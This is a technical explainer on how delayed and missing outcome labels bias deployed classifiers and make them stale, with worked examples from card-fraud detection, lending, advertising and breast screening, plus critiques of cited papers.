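# Delayed ground-truth labels in deployed classifiers: bias, model staleness and the methods used to cope

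## Outcomes that arrive after the prediction, and how long they take

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes: a card payment into fraudulent or genuine, a loan applicant into likely or unlikely to repay, a mammogram into suspicious or clear. Most classifiers in commercial and medical use learn from past cases whose true class, called the label or ground truth, is already known. For a new case, the label often does not exist yet when the classifier has to decide. A bank finds out that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder complains, and a lender finds out about a default when the instalments stop. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. Researchers who study data streams, which are data that arrive continuously, call it verification latency.

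Delayed labels are hard to handle mainly because conditions change while the outcomes are still arriving. A bank could wait until it knows every outcome and then train on complete records, but fraudsters change their methods and customers change their habits, so those records may be out of date.

### From training to retraining

Take a bank that issues cards and approves 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 1%, or 10,000, eventually turn out to be fraud. For each payment the bank records a set of features, such as the amount, the country, the kind of shop and the time since the card's last use. Write x for the features and y for the label, with y = 1 for fraud and y = 0 for a genuine payment. To train a classifier, the bank takes a table of past payments with both x and y filled in, and an algorithm adjusts a function f until f(x) comes as close as it can to P(y = 1 | x), the probability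 of fraud given the features. "Close" has an exact meaning here. The algorithm minimises the average over all training cases of

−[y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))],

a penalty that grows large when f gave a low probability to something that then happened.

The bank then deploys the model, which scores each payment as it comes in. The bank sends payments that score above some threshold to a human reviewer or refuses them. The model normally stays unchanged until the bank replaces it with one trained on newer cases.

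The bank needs y for training, because the penalty can't be calculated without it, and later to learn how often the live model is wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between the decision and the label a blind period, when the model is in use but nobody can check it against outcomes. The paper also notes that regulated institutions put new software through quality assurance and manual validation before release, so the newest labels used to train a live model are older than the label delay alone would suggest.

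Refused payments never receive a label, since a payment that never went through cannot turn out to be fraudulent, so the example bank counts only approved payments. The share left out can be large. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard used a dataset of more than three million card transactions a month, about half of which the issuing bank had declined.

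### Labels that come at once, late or never

*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as V = T(y) − T(x), the time between the features becoming available and the label becoming available. There are three regimes. With no delay, the label arrives before the next case needs a prediction, as in a forecast of electricity demand for the next few minutes. With a finite delay, V is positive but limited, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes delays that are the same for every case from delays that vary at random. With an infinite delay, the label never arrives.

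In card fraud detection, some labels arrive late and others never arrive because the customer did not notice the payment or did not complain. Gomes and colleagues would call this data delayed and partially labelled. In 2021 they judged that researchers had hardly explored this combination, and that most work on partly labelled streams assumed that the labels that did arrive came immediately.

While a bank is waiting, it cannot tell whether a complaint will arrive late or never. Customers report payments they did not make but do not call to confirm the ones they did, so the bank labels a payment genuine once enough time has passed without a complaint. A label is mature once the outcome is no longer expected to change, and immature before that. A fake negative is a fraudulent payment recorded as genuine because the complaint has not arrived yet.

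### What changes in the meantime

Drift is the general term for change in the data a deployed model receives. The joint distribution of features and labels factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and it helps to ask whether P(x), P(y | x) or both changed.

In covariate drift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. In August more of the bank's customers pay abroad, but a given kind of foreign payment is as risky as it was in May. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. For example, small purchases become riskier if a gang starts using them to test stolen card numbers. Sethi and colleagues use both terms this way. Researchers who study data streams often call concept drift "real drift" and usually use "virtual drift" to mean covariate drift, though Oliveira and colleagues use the latter term for a change in P(x | y), the distribution of features within each class.

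The third case is a change in class frequency. The share of payments that are fraudulent, P(y = 1), changes, but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Suppose the share doubles from 1% to 2%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud for every payment rise by the same factor, (2/98) ÷ (1/99), or about 2.02. A payment that the model scores at 20% has odds of 0.25 under the old frequency and about 0.51 under the new one, or a probability of 34%. The model still ranks payments in the right order, but its probabilities are all too low, so too few payments exceed the threshold.

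Drift also differs in pace. Oliveira and colleagues distinguish sudden drift, incremental drift that passes through intermediate states, gradual drift in which the old and new situations coexist for a while, and recurring drift in which an earlier situation returns. A leaked database of card numbers would cause sudden drift, and the Christmas season would cause recurring drift.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept drift

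The bank has plenty of recent payments without labels, but these may not be enough to tell whether the model still works. For example, the bank might have 1,000 payments from each of two months, with the kind of shop as the only feature.

| Shop | Payments, January | Frauds, January | Payments, February | Frauds, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 500 | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Groceries | 500 | 0 | 500 | 10 |

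A model trained on January scores electronics at 2% and groceries at 0%. If the bank reviews every electronics payment, it catches all ten frauds in January and none in February. Yet the two months are identical without the fraud columns. They have the same number of payments per shop, the same average score of 1%, and the same value for anything else computed from features and scores.

More unlabelled data would not reveal a change in P(y | x) alone. Unlabelled cases are draws from P(x), so if two situations differ only in P(y | x), they produce any given set of unlabelled cases with the same probability, and no statistical test can tell them apart. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates this limit with 1.37 million loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. Solozobov simulated concept drift by altering outcomes and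 leaving the features alone, then tracked four monitors that work without labels: the distribution of scores, the distribution of features, and two measures of the model's confidence. None of them changed in any time window. This adds no evidence about the world, because the monitors do not use outcomes and so cannot respond to them, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the structure of the method.

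The table is an extreme case. When fraudsters move from electronics to groceries, the mix of payments normally changes. It also changes when fraud becomes more or less common, provided that frauds and genuine payments look different. But with fraud at 1% the change is small, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes fraudsters who adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of ordinary customers. Harmless covariate drift, such as that caused by the August holidays, can shift the features a great deal. Inferring errors from a change in the inputs always requires an assumption about how inputs and outcomes are related, which can be tested only with labels.

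### How long labels take

For payment fraud, recent papers give a delay of one to six months. Sethi and colleagues attribute it to long investigations, customer disputes and chargeback periods, but they take the figure from earlier work rather than measuring it on their own payments. Solozobov gives 30 to 180 days without citing a source. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, however, puts the delay at days or weeks. Card scheme rules account for most of this disagreement.

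A chargeback is a forced reversal of a payment, which the cardholder's bank starts against the merchant's side. Visa's April 2024 rulebook (Visa, 2024) allows the cardholder's bank to dispute the common types of fraud up to 120 calendar days after Visa processed the payment. Two payment processors' documents, Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes* and Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, give the same limit for Mastercard; the latter lists 120 days for most schemes and 180 for China's UnionPay. If the merchant contests the claim, more deadlines follow. The table adds up the deadlines, assuming that the customer complains on the last possible day and every party uses its full allowance.

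| Step (days) | Visa fraud dispute, per Adyen | Mastercard, per Adyen | Mastercard, per Elavon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank opens the dispute | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Merchant's side responds | 18 (9 in the US and Canada) | 40 | 45 |
| Further exchange up to a decision or arbitration | 45 | 70 | 85 |
| Total | 183 | 230 | 250 |

Six months is about right as an upper limit for Visa and somewhat short for Mastercard. The lower end of one month depends on how soon people read their statements, not on the rules.

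The delay also depends on who receives the label. The cardholder's bank learns of the problem as soon as the customer calls, and Visa requires it to report most disputed fraud before opening a dispute. The merchant finds out only when the chargeback arrives. The label for the same payment can therefore take days or weeks to reach the bank and months to reach the merchant. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which trains models of payment risk, counts a payment as fraud if there is either a bank report or a fraud chargeback.

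Some frauds never produce a chargeback. Visa does not allow disputes over online payments that the bank itself authenticated through Visa Secure, an extra check at internet checkout, or over payments on an account with more than 35 disputes in the preceding 120 days. A merchant that uses chargebacks as its only label will permanently label these frauds as genuine payments. Disputes about goods and services, where the customer did make the payment, have different time limits. Under Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023), a bank must generally wait 30 days before it acts on an undelivered order with no stated delivery date, and when an ongoing service stops, the last possible date for a dispute is 540 days after the payment. Some labels for a model that predicts all kinds of chargebacks can therefore take about a year and a half to become final.

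Fraud labels for instant bank transfers arrive much sooner. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, draws its reporting delays from a mixture fitted to the central bank's complaint statistics. The fast group, 35% of frauds, has a median delay of 20 minutes, and the slow group has a median of 120 hours. In the simulator's source figures, customers contest 0.030% of transactions and banks accept the claim for 0.0056%, fewer than one contested payment in five, so a complaint is only a provisional label.

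Corporate fraud can take years to detect. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) found that only 30% of cases came to light in the year of the fraud, and that the longest delays in its three datasets were 10, 11 and 16 years. About 2% of cases were still undetected after eight years, so the study excluded all supposedly honest cases from the most recent eight years when testing.

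The final outcome of a consumer loan can take as long as the loan itself to arrive. Solozobov gives a delay of 12 to 36 months and ties the range to loan maturity, again without a source. The range is reasonable for loan terms, although LendingClub, whose data he used, also made five-year loans. Defaults can be known much sooner than full repayments. Lenders commonly declare a default when a payment is 90 days overdue, so with monthly instalments the earliest default falls around day 120, while the bank can be certain of full repayment only when the last instalment has been paid. Many lenders instead label a loan by its state after a fixed period, often one or two years, which gives them labels sooner but misses the late defaults.

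In online advertising, the event to predict is a conversion, such as a purchase after a click on an advertisement. The purchase can follow within minutes or weeks. Advertisers limit this delay by choosing an attribution window, commonly 7 or 30 days, after which purchases do not count. The label "no conversion" becomes final when the window closes.

Malware labels have no fixed date on which they become final. The label for a new file usually comes from the verdicts of antivirus products, and few of them may recognise new malware on the first day. Analysts examine samples and update detection rules over the following weeks, which changes some labels from clean to malicious and corrects false alarms. Researchers who assemble malware datasets therefore often rescan the files months later.

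In breast screening, the delay depends on the prediction. If the reader of a mammogram, human or machine, flags it as suspicious, further imaging and a biopsy show within weeks whether the woman has cancer. If the reader passes it as clear, there is no follow-up, and a missed cancer is found only when she notices a symptom between rounds (an interval cancer) or at her next screening, two years later in much of Europe and three in the United Kingdom. A clinic therefore learns about false alarms sooner than misses, so early results will make a new classifier look better than it is.

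### The maturity curve

A single figure such as "one to six months" hides what one needs to know for training, namely how much has arrived by a given age. The maturity curve F(w) is the share of the eventually confirmed positive cases whose label has arrived w days after the prediction. With D for the delay of a case,

F(w) = P(D ≤ w | y = 1).

Suppose fraud labels at the example bank arrive at an exponential rate of 0.03 a day, so about 3% of the frauds still undiscovered come to light each day. The share of frauds labelled within w days is then F(w) = 1 − e^(−0.03w), and the median delay is ln 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 23 days. F is about 19% after 7 days, 59% after 30, 83% after 60 and 93% after 90. Of the 10,000 frauds in a month's payments, about 5,900 are labelled within 30 days of the payment and about 670 are still unlabelled after 90 days.

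This curve simplifies the documented delays. It has 2.7% of frauds surfacing after day 120, when Visa no longer accepts new disputes. It also assumes a constant daily rate, but Brazil's instant payments have a fast and a slow group, and Mastercard's compulsory waits would keep the curve for undelivered goods near zero for the first month. Its advantages are that it has only one parameter and a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

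A real bank has to estimate F from its own records, and it will overestimate the share of labels that arrive quickly if it counts only the frauds confirmed so far. Suppose the bank opened three months ago and all of a month's payments fall on one day, so that its three batches are now 30, 60 and 90 days old. The confirmed frauds so far number 5,934 in the youngest batch, 8,347 in the middle one and 9,328 in the oldest, or 23,609 in total. In each batch, 5,934 labels arrived within 30 days, or 17,802 in total. Dividing 17,802 by 23,609 gives an estimate that 75% of labels arrive within 30 days, but the true figure is 59%. The estimate is too high because many of the younger batches' slower labels have not arrived yet and so are missing from the 23,609.

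Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, was made for this. Its standard problem is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive: their survival times are unknown, but it is known that they exceed the time so far, and leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Payments without a complaint are in the same position. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual tool, goes through the ages one interval at a time. For each interval j it takes the number of labels that arrived, d_j, and divides by the number of cases that had reached that age and were still waiting, n_j. The share labelled by the end of interval k is then

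G = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − d_k/n_k).

In the example, the first interval uses all three batches, and 17,802 of their 3,000,000 payments received labels. The second uses only the two older batches, where 4,826 of the 1,988,132 payments still waiting received labels. The third uses only the oldest batch, where 981 of 991,653 did. Multiplying the shares left unlabelled in each interval gives 99.07%, so G = 0.93% at 90 days.

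G is the share of all payments that carry a fraud label by that age, so it equals the fraud rate times F. It levels off at 1% instead of 100% because most payments are genuine and never get a fraud label. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when a treatment cures some of the patients. To recover F, the bank has to divide G by the level at which it flattens out, which it has not reached after 90 days. If the bank used the 90-day value as the final one, it would put F(30) at 64%, which is still too high.

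One remedy is to wait until batches are older. *TRIDENT-Seq* reports the shares of fraud labels that arrived within 30, 60, 90 and 120 days for payments from April and May 2026. These shares are also based only on labels that had arrived by October 26. But the payments were then 148 to 208 days old, past the usual deadline for a dispute, so few labels should still be missing. On the example bank's curve, about 1% would be missing at 148 days.

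The other remedy is to assume a shape for the delay distribution. The oldest batch gained 5,934, 2,413 and 981 labels in its three months, and each number after the first is about 0.407 times the one before. If that ratio holds indefinitely, the total is 5,934 ÷ (1 − 0.407), or about 10,000, which is correct because the delays in this example are exponential. If there were also a second, slower group of complaints, the early ratios would be too low and the bank would underestimate how many labels were still to come, and the data from the first 90 days might not reveal the error.

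Both remedies also assume that new frauds surface as quickly as old ones. The speed can differ between customers, which a bank can handle by using a separate curve for each group. It can also change suddenly. For Brazil's 2026 rules, *PixSim* sets the median time to open a complaint at 63 seconds, compared with the earlier mixture of minutes and days. After such a change, the older batches give the wrong curve and the newer ones are too recent to show the whole of the new curve.

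## How training on unfinished labels biases a model

When a bank trains on recent payments, every fraud not yet reported enters the training data as a fake negative, meaning a fraud labeled as genuine. A bank that waits before training will still have some fake negatives, because some frauds surface only after the waiting period ends. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, gives one month as an example of the wait before undisputed payments count as genuine, and some frauds take longer than that to surface.

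### What the model learns instead of the fraud probability

Write p(x) for the true probability of fraud, P(y = 1 | x), and s for the label in the bank's records when a payment is w days old. The record shows s = 1 only if the payment is a fraud and the complaint has already arrived, so

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(D ≤ w | y = 1, x).

If all kinds of fraud surface at the same pace, the last factor is the maturity curve F(w), and the right-hand side becomes p(x)F(w).

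If a share q of the payments with the same features have s = 1, the average penalty for predicting f on them is −[q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − f)], which is smallest at f = q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, f(x) therefore ends up at p(x)F(w). Training has worked correctly, but the model has learned to predict a complaint within w days, which is a different event from fraud.

On the example bank's curve, F(30) is 59%, so a model trained on 30-day-old payments estimates the overall fraud rate at 0.59% when the true rate is 1%.

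This product also appears in positive-unlabelled learning, where some positive cases have a label and all other cases have none. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) defines the label frequency c as the share of positives with a label, and notes that a naive classifier estimates the probability of having a label. F(w) is a label frequency that rises as cases get older. Using one F for all cases means assuming that every positive is equally likely to have its label, an assumption that *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) credits to Elkan and Noto (2008).

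Under that assumption the model still ranks payments correctly, because every probability shrinks by the same factor, and for some systems this is enough. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes a payment-risk model that Ant International uses to rank payments and intervene on the riskiest 0.5% of traffic. A common factor doesn't change which payments those are. It does matter to a bank with a fixed threshold. If the bank reviews everything the model scores above 20%, a model trained at 30 days leads it to review only payments with a true probability above 34%, and those between 20% and 34% go through without a review.

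In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained default classifiers on Freddie Mac mortgages using the labels as they stood at the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, counting every loan that had not yet defaulted as good. They then compared the predicted default rates for the six most recent loan years with what later happened. The predictions were too low, with a median error of 66% for the years up to 2012 and 59% after that. Classifiers trained on the final outcomes were off by 3%. The ranking of loans suffered much less. The chance that a random defaulter scores above a random non-defaulter fell from 0.854 to 0.810 in the earlier period and from 0.790 to 0.739 in the later one. Immature labels don't explain all of the error in the earlier period, because the housing crisis raised default rates tenfold while the most exposed loans were still young.

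Fake negatives also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose the bank's model flags 1,000 payments and half are frauds. After 30 days, complaints have confirmed about 297 of them, so the bank would estimate the model's precision (the share of flagged cases that are frauds) at 30% when it is 50%. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a real example. The curve of confirmed frauds on a platform flattened while the detector kept flagging accounts, and many accounts missing from the list of known fraudsters were banned in later fraud cases.

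### When some frauds surface more slowly than others

Using one maturity curve for all cases is a simplification, since some customers notice fraud sooner than others. If the delay depends on the features x, the model learns p(x)F(w | x), the probability that a case is fraudulent and is reported within the window w, so it may rank cases in the wrong order.

Suppose half of the bank's customers get a phone alert for every payment and the other half read a monthly statement. Both groups have a true fraud rate of 1%, but complaints arrive at a rate of 0.05 a day in the alert group and 0.01 a day in the statement group.

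| Age of the payments | Recorded fraud, alert group | Recorded fraud, statement group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.78% | 0.26% | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 0.99% | 0.59% | 1.7 |
| 180 days | 1.00% | 0.83% | 1.2 |

At 30 days, the statement group appears to have a third of the alert group's fraud rate. Even if its true rate were almost three times the alert group's, the model would still rank it lower, and the bank would send its reviewers to the wrong payments. Waiting longer narrows the gap, but slowly.

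Yin and colleagues prove that, for the common families of timing curves, the type of case that develops more slowly has a smaller share of its outcomes on record wherever labels are incomplete. This distortion appeared in their mortgage data during the crisis years. It remained after they adjusted each loan year for its own maturity, because that adjustment treats all loans from the same year alike.

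The delay can also differ because a kind of payment is new. Suppose a gang begins an attack that produces the same number of payments each day, half of them fraudulent. After ten days these payments are between 0 and 10 days old, and the average of F over those ages is

1 − (1 − e^(−0.3)) ÷ 0.3 = 13.6%.

A model trained on all these payments learns a fraud probability of 0.5 × 13.6%, or about 7%. If the bank retrains every day, the estimate passes the 20% threshold only after about 38 days. A gang that changes its method every month would stay below the threshold, even though half of its payments are fraudulent.

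The bank cannot detect this bias from the number of complaints alone. It has about 68 complaints for 1,000 payments from the attack, which is consistent with either 500 frauds, most of them not yet reported, or 68 frauds, all reported. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the general problem that, when labels are missing, the data alone cannot show whether there are few positives or a low label frequency. The bank's past records give F only for established kinds of payment. For a new kind, it has to use F from other payments, but victims of the new attack may be slower or quicker to notice the fraud.

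### Four gates between a fraud and its label

Delay is one of several reasons why a fraud can be missing from the records. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a theoretical paper from Mastercard, describes four gates and illustrates them with a network that processes 1,000,000 payments a month, 10,000 of them fraudulent. This number includes frauds that the network stops, unlike the example bank's 10,000.

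| Gate | What goes wrong | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The payment is declined, so no outcome exists | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Reporting | The cardholder doesn't notice, or the bank absorbs the loss | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Delay | The label has not arrived when training starts | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Corruption | The label carries the wrong code | 200 | 2,300 |

The remaining training data contains about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds among some 960,000 payments, a rate of 0.24%, or about a quarter of the true rate. The paper contains no transaction data. Its counts are round numbers chosen to show the mechanism, so 0.24% is not a measurement of any network.

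In the illustration, waiting achieves little on its own because it recovers only the labels held up at the delay gate and none from the other three gates. If the network waited until every reported fraud had its label, and 8% of labels were still wrong, it would have about 3,700 correct labels and a recorded fraud rate of 0.38%.

Some genuine payments are also wrongly labelled as fraud, and the count leaves these out. Customers dispute purchases they have forgotten, and some dispute purchases they remember in order to get the money back. Dhama says, without giving a source, that 5–15% of labelled genuine payments in a typical network carry a fraud label.

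The share of frauds that are labeled in time depends on the kind of fraud. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, assigns illustrative rates to purchases with stolen cards: 60% are approved, victims report 75% of those, and 85% of the reports arrive in time, which leaves 38%. Synthetic identity fraud is at the other extreme. Criminals invent a person, build up a credit history through months of ordinary purchases, then borrow as much as they can and disappear. No victim complains during the build-up, and a label arrives only when the bank writes off the debt. A model trained on complaints therefore learns most about stolen cards and learns to treat the build-up purchases as genuine.

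### Why more data does not remove the bias

More data reduces sampling error but not the bias from unfinished labels. With 1,000,000 payments aged 30 days, the example bank estimates the fraud rate at 0.593%, which is 0.41 percentage points too low, with a standard error of about 0.008 points. With 100 times as many payments of the same age, the standard error falls to 0.0008 points, but the estimate stays at 0.593%.

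Dhama gives a formula for a related bias. Let f(x) be the true fraud probability, and let q(x) be the propensity, here the probability that the label passes the authorisation, reporting and delay gates. If the network estimates the fraud rate from labelled payments alone, the error tends to

Cov(f, q) ÷ E[q],

the covariance between fraud risk and propensity, divided by the average propensity. Take two equally common kinds of payment, one with 0.5% fraud and a propensity of 90%, the other with 1.5% fraud and a propensity of 30%. The true rate is 1%. The covariance is −0.15 percentage points and the average propensity is 60%, so the error is −0.25 points and the network sees 0.75%. The number of payments doesn't appear in the formula. Dhama's proposed remedy, a triply robust estimator, divides by estimated propensities and adds predictions for the missing labels.

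The formula suits an insurer that investigates some claims and learns whether each claim it investigates was fraudulent. It fits card payments badly because Dhama assumes that, given the features, the chance of a report doesn't depend on whether the payment is a fraud, whereas cardholders rarely report payments they made themselves. Nearly all reported payments are frauds or disputed as frauds, so a fraud rate based on them alone would be close to 100%. The 0.24% in the illustration comes instead from counting unreported payments as genuine. An approved payment then gets a score of p(x) · r(x) · F(w | x), where r(x) is the share of frauds with features x that someone eventually reports.

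This difference affects the direction of the error. Under Dhama's formula, the estimate rises if clear-cut frauds get their labels sooner. If payments with no fraud report are counted as genuine, late and missing reports can only lower the estimate. Adding more payments doesn't correct the error in either case.

One common kind of training system chooses its own training window by comparing recent data with older data and dropping the older part if it looks different. Yin and colleagues prove that, even without drift, such rules end up keeping only the youngest group of cases once the sample is large. In the example bank's three monthly batches, the recorded fraud rates are 0.59% at 30 days, 0.83% at 60 and 0.93% at 90. With 1,000 payments in each batch, that is about 6, 8 and 9 frauds, which are too close for a test to tell apart, so the rule keeps all three batches and estimates 0.79%.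 With 1,000,000 in each, the two youngest batches differ by about 20 standard errors, so the rule drops the older, more complete batches as if fraud had fallen, and estimates 0.59%. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the median error of one such rule rose with the sample size to 80% in simulations and 90% on mortgages.

### How a model confirms itself

Some cases never get a label, however long one waits, because the decision itself prevents the outcome, as when a payment is declined. Labels that exist only for the other cases are called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the term with the example of bail. A defendant kept in jail cannot fail to appear in court, so nobody learns what would have happened on release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical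 testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing.

The bias grows when a new model is trained on the previous model's decisions. A bank can treat its declined payments in two ways, and both introduce bias.

If the bank leaves out the payments it rejects, it trains only on the kinds of payment it already accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the resulting model can end up as far from the right one as the set of possible models allows, even if the world never changes. In a lending version of their small example, 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, which raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount. If θ starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only group B, sees every loan repaid, and retrains. A larger θ fits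 these loans better, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. Group A then gets the lowest possible score, although everyone in it would repay. With labels for everyone, retraining would have given θ = 0 and equal scores.

The example depends on a very crude model. If the model had a separate parameter for each group, the lender would have learned nothing about A instead of something false. But real models also apply patterns from the cases they have to the cases they lack, and a lender without any outcomes for A would keep rejecting A with either model.

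The other option is to record declined cases as confirmed frauds. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues describe this as common practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022). They tested it on more than 500,000 online bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They retrained a classifier over four monthly steps, each time marking as fraud every application in the training and validation data that earlier models had flagged. At each step they set the threshold so that the classifier appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. Measured against the true labels, the share of honest applicants flagged rose from 8% to 30% in the older age group and reached 15% in the younger one.

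The operator doesn't notice because the validation data contains the same wrong labels. Suppose a first model flags 5% of honest applicants, and the records label them as frauds. The next model learns to flag similar applicants, validation counts those flags as correct, and the 5% limit on false positives now applies only to the remaining 95%. If each model repeated all the earlier models' mistakes, the true false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 9.75%, 14.3% and 18.5% over four models. This idealised calculation gives a rise of the same order as the experiment. Pombal and colleagues also tried dropping the oldest training data, which seemed to narrow the gap between the apparent and true rates but widen the gap between age groups.

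Which errors stay hidden depends on what the decision prevents. *SR-Fraud* (2026) notes that in card payments, a missed fraud shows up among the settled payments, but when a legitimate payment is blocked, its outcome is never observed. A fraud model can therefore become too strict without anyone finding out. In insurance, missed fraud stays hidden because insurers establish fraud by investigating. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest scores and never those with the lowest. A new type of fraud with a low score is never investigated, so it gets no label and its score stays low. The remedy is to let through some payments the model would block, or to investigate some claims it scores low, which costs money.

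### A theoretical limit on fraud detection

If labels are this incomplete, is there a level of error that no algorithm can get below? Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, derives one. For each payment the system chooses to approve, decline or challenge it, for example by asking for an extra check, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret R over T payments is its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in some set of candidates, chosen with hindsight. Dhama's theorem states that for any algorithm there is some environment in which

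R ≥ c · √[ (KT + D) · ln N ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − ε₁₀ − ε₀₁)²) ].

K is the number of actions, here 3, and N measures the size of the set of candidate policies. The constant c has no stated value. The denominator describes how much the labels reveal:

- γ is the share of labels that banks never report.
- δ is the share of payments that the system declines.
- ε₁₀ is the probability that a fraud's label reads genuine, and ε₀₁ the probability that a genuine payment's label reads fraud. Their sum enters as a square because the number of noisy labels needed to tell two situations apart grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength.

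If a third of labels are never reported, 4% of payments are declined, ε₁₀ = 5% and ε₀₁ = 10%, the limit rises by about 47%.

The formula represents delay as D, the sum of all label delays, each counted as the number of payments processed while the system waits. The example bank's average complaint takes 33 days, during which the bank handles about 1.1 million payments, so 10,000 frauds give a D of about 11 billion, compared with 3 million for KT. By this formula, delay does the bank far more harm than under-reporting, declines and miscoding combined.

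The result has little bearing on a real bank, though. With c and ln N both set to 1, the formula gives a minimum regret of about 155,000 for the month, but a bank that approved every payment would have a regret of at most 10,000, one for each fraud. The two figures are consistent because the theorem concerns the worst environment that an adversary could construct, with no cap on how common fraud is. Dhama partly acknowledges this, noting that the bound does not imply that any production system is near the limit and is meant to show where improvement would help most.

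Dhama also concludes that better reporting can help more than using a more complex model, because model complexity enters the formula only through ln N. That doesn't follow, because regret measures the distance to the best policy in the set, and the best policy in a richer set is better. The formula therefore leaves out the gain a bank hopes to get from a more complex model.

Uneven label maturity is worse than uniform maturity with the same average, because the limit depends on the average of 1/q, where q now stands for the share of usable information from each kind of payment. For the alert and statement groups at 30 days, all else equal, the average of 1/F is 2.57, compared with 1.93 for a uniform F of 52%, so the limit is about 15% higher when maturity is uneven.

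Dhama also argues that attackers gain by striking where labels are slowest, such as cross-border payments with long disputes, and that they need to know only the delays, not the model. The proof has a weakness. The main theorem leaves out a separate maturity factor, partly because D already covers delay and, according to the appendix, including both would count it twice. The result on attackers includes both, so by the appendix's reasoning it double-counts delay. Dhama adds that the damage can be made "arbitrarily worse" than average figures suggest, but no loss can exceed 1 per payment.

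The basic idea holds without the theorem. Suppose half the payments in the new attack are fraudulent and the bank retrains daily on all of them. The model's score for the attack passes 20% after about 23 days if the victims belong to the alert group, and after about 113 days if they belong to the statement group. Slow complaints therefore give the gang about five times as long, provided the bank relies only on the model and nothing else reveals the attack.

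Dhama supports the claim that fraudsters choose their targets this way by appealing to what practitioners already believe, but the claim needs to be tested with data. Finding more fraud among customers who are slow to complain would not confirm it, because a stolen card keeps working until its owner notices, so thieves do better with these customers even if the bank has no model. Fraudsters may also avoid some segments where complaints arrive slowly, for instance if banks decline more cross-border payments. To separate these explanations, a bank would have to compare how long similar attacks last in segments with different delays, before and after retraining.

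## How waiting for labels makes a model out of date

The bank can avoid most fake negatives by training only on payments old enough for their complaints to have arrived. Its training data are then weeks or months old, and the model makes extra errors on today's payments because fraud has changed since. This extra error is the model's staleness, and learning theory gives an upper bound on it.

### An upper bound on staleness

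Suppose the bank numbers payments in order of arrival and receives every label exactly d payments late. It picks a rule from some class by training on the n newest labelled payments. Suppose also that the error rate of every rule in the class changes by at most a from one payment to the next.

The training payments are between d and d + n payments old, or d + n/2 on average. A rule's average error over the training window therefore differs from its error today by at most a(d + n/2).

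The bank knows only the share of the n payments that the rule got wrong, not that average error. If the payments are independent, the two differ by at most about √(V/n), up to a constant factor, for all rules in the class at once. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. For linear rules with k features, V = k + 1.

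Training picks the rule with the fewest mistakes in the window. Both gaps can make this rule look better than it is, and both can make today's best rule look worse than it is, so each counts twice. The excess error, meaning the error of the chosen rule minus that of the best rule in the class, is at most

2√(V/n) + 2a(d + n/2) = 2√(V/n) + an + 2ad.

A larger n shrinks the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at n = (V/a²)^(1/3), which leaves

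excess error ≤ 3(Va)^(1/3) + 2ad.

The cube-root term remains even if labels arrive immediately, because the bank needs many payments to train the model and the oldest are already out of date. Delay adds error proportional to its length times the speed of drift. The best window size n doesn't depend on the delay d, so late labels alone are no reason to train on a longer or shorter window.

The example bank approves about 33,000 payments a day. Suppose one fraud in a hundred changes its method each day, which affects 0.01% of payments. Then a is 0.01% ÷ 33,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁹. With 99 features and a linear rule, V is 100. The best window is 2.2 million payments, or about 67 days' worth, and the bound on excess error is 2.0 percentage points with immediate labels. A 30-day wait for labels adds 0.6 points to the bound. These figures are useless as a forecast, since a bank that approved every payment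 would be wrong only 1% of the time. The formula gives an upper bound for the worst way fraud could change, and real staleness can be far smaller.

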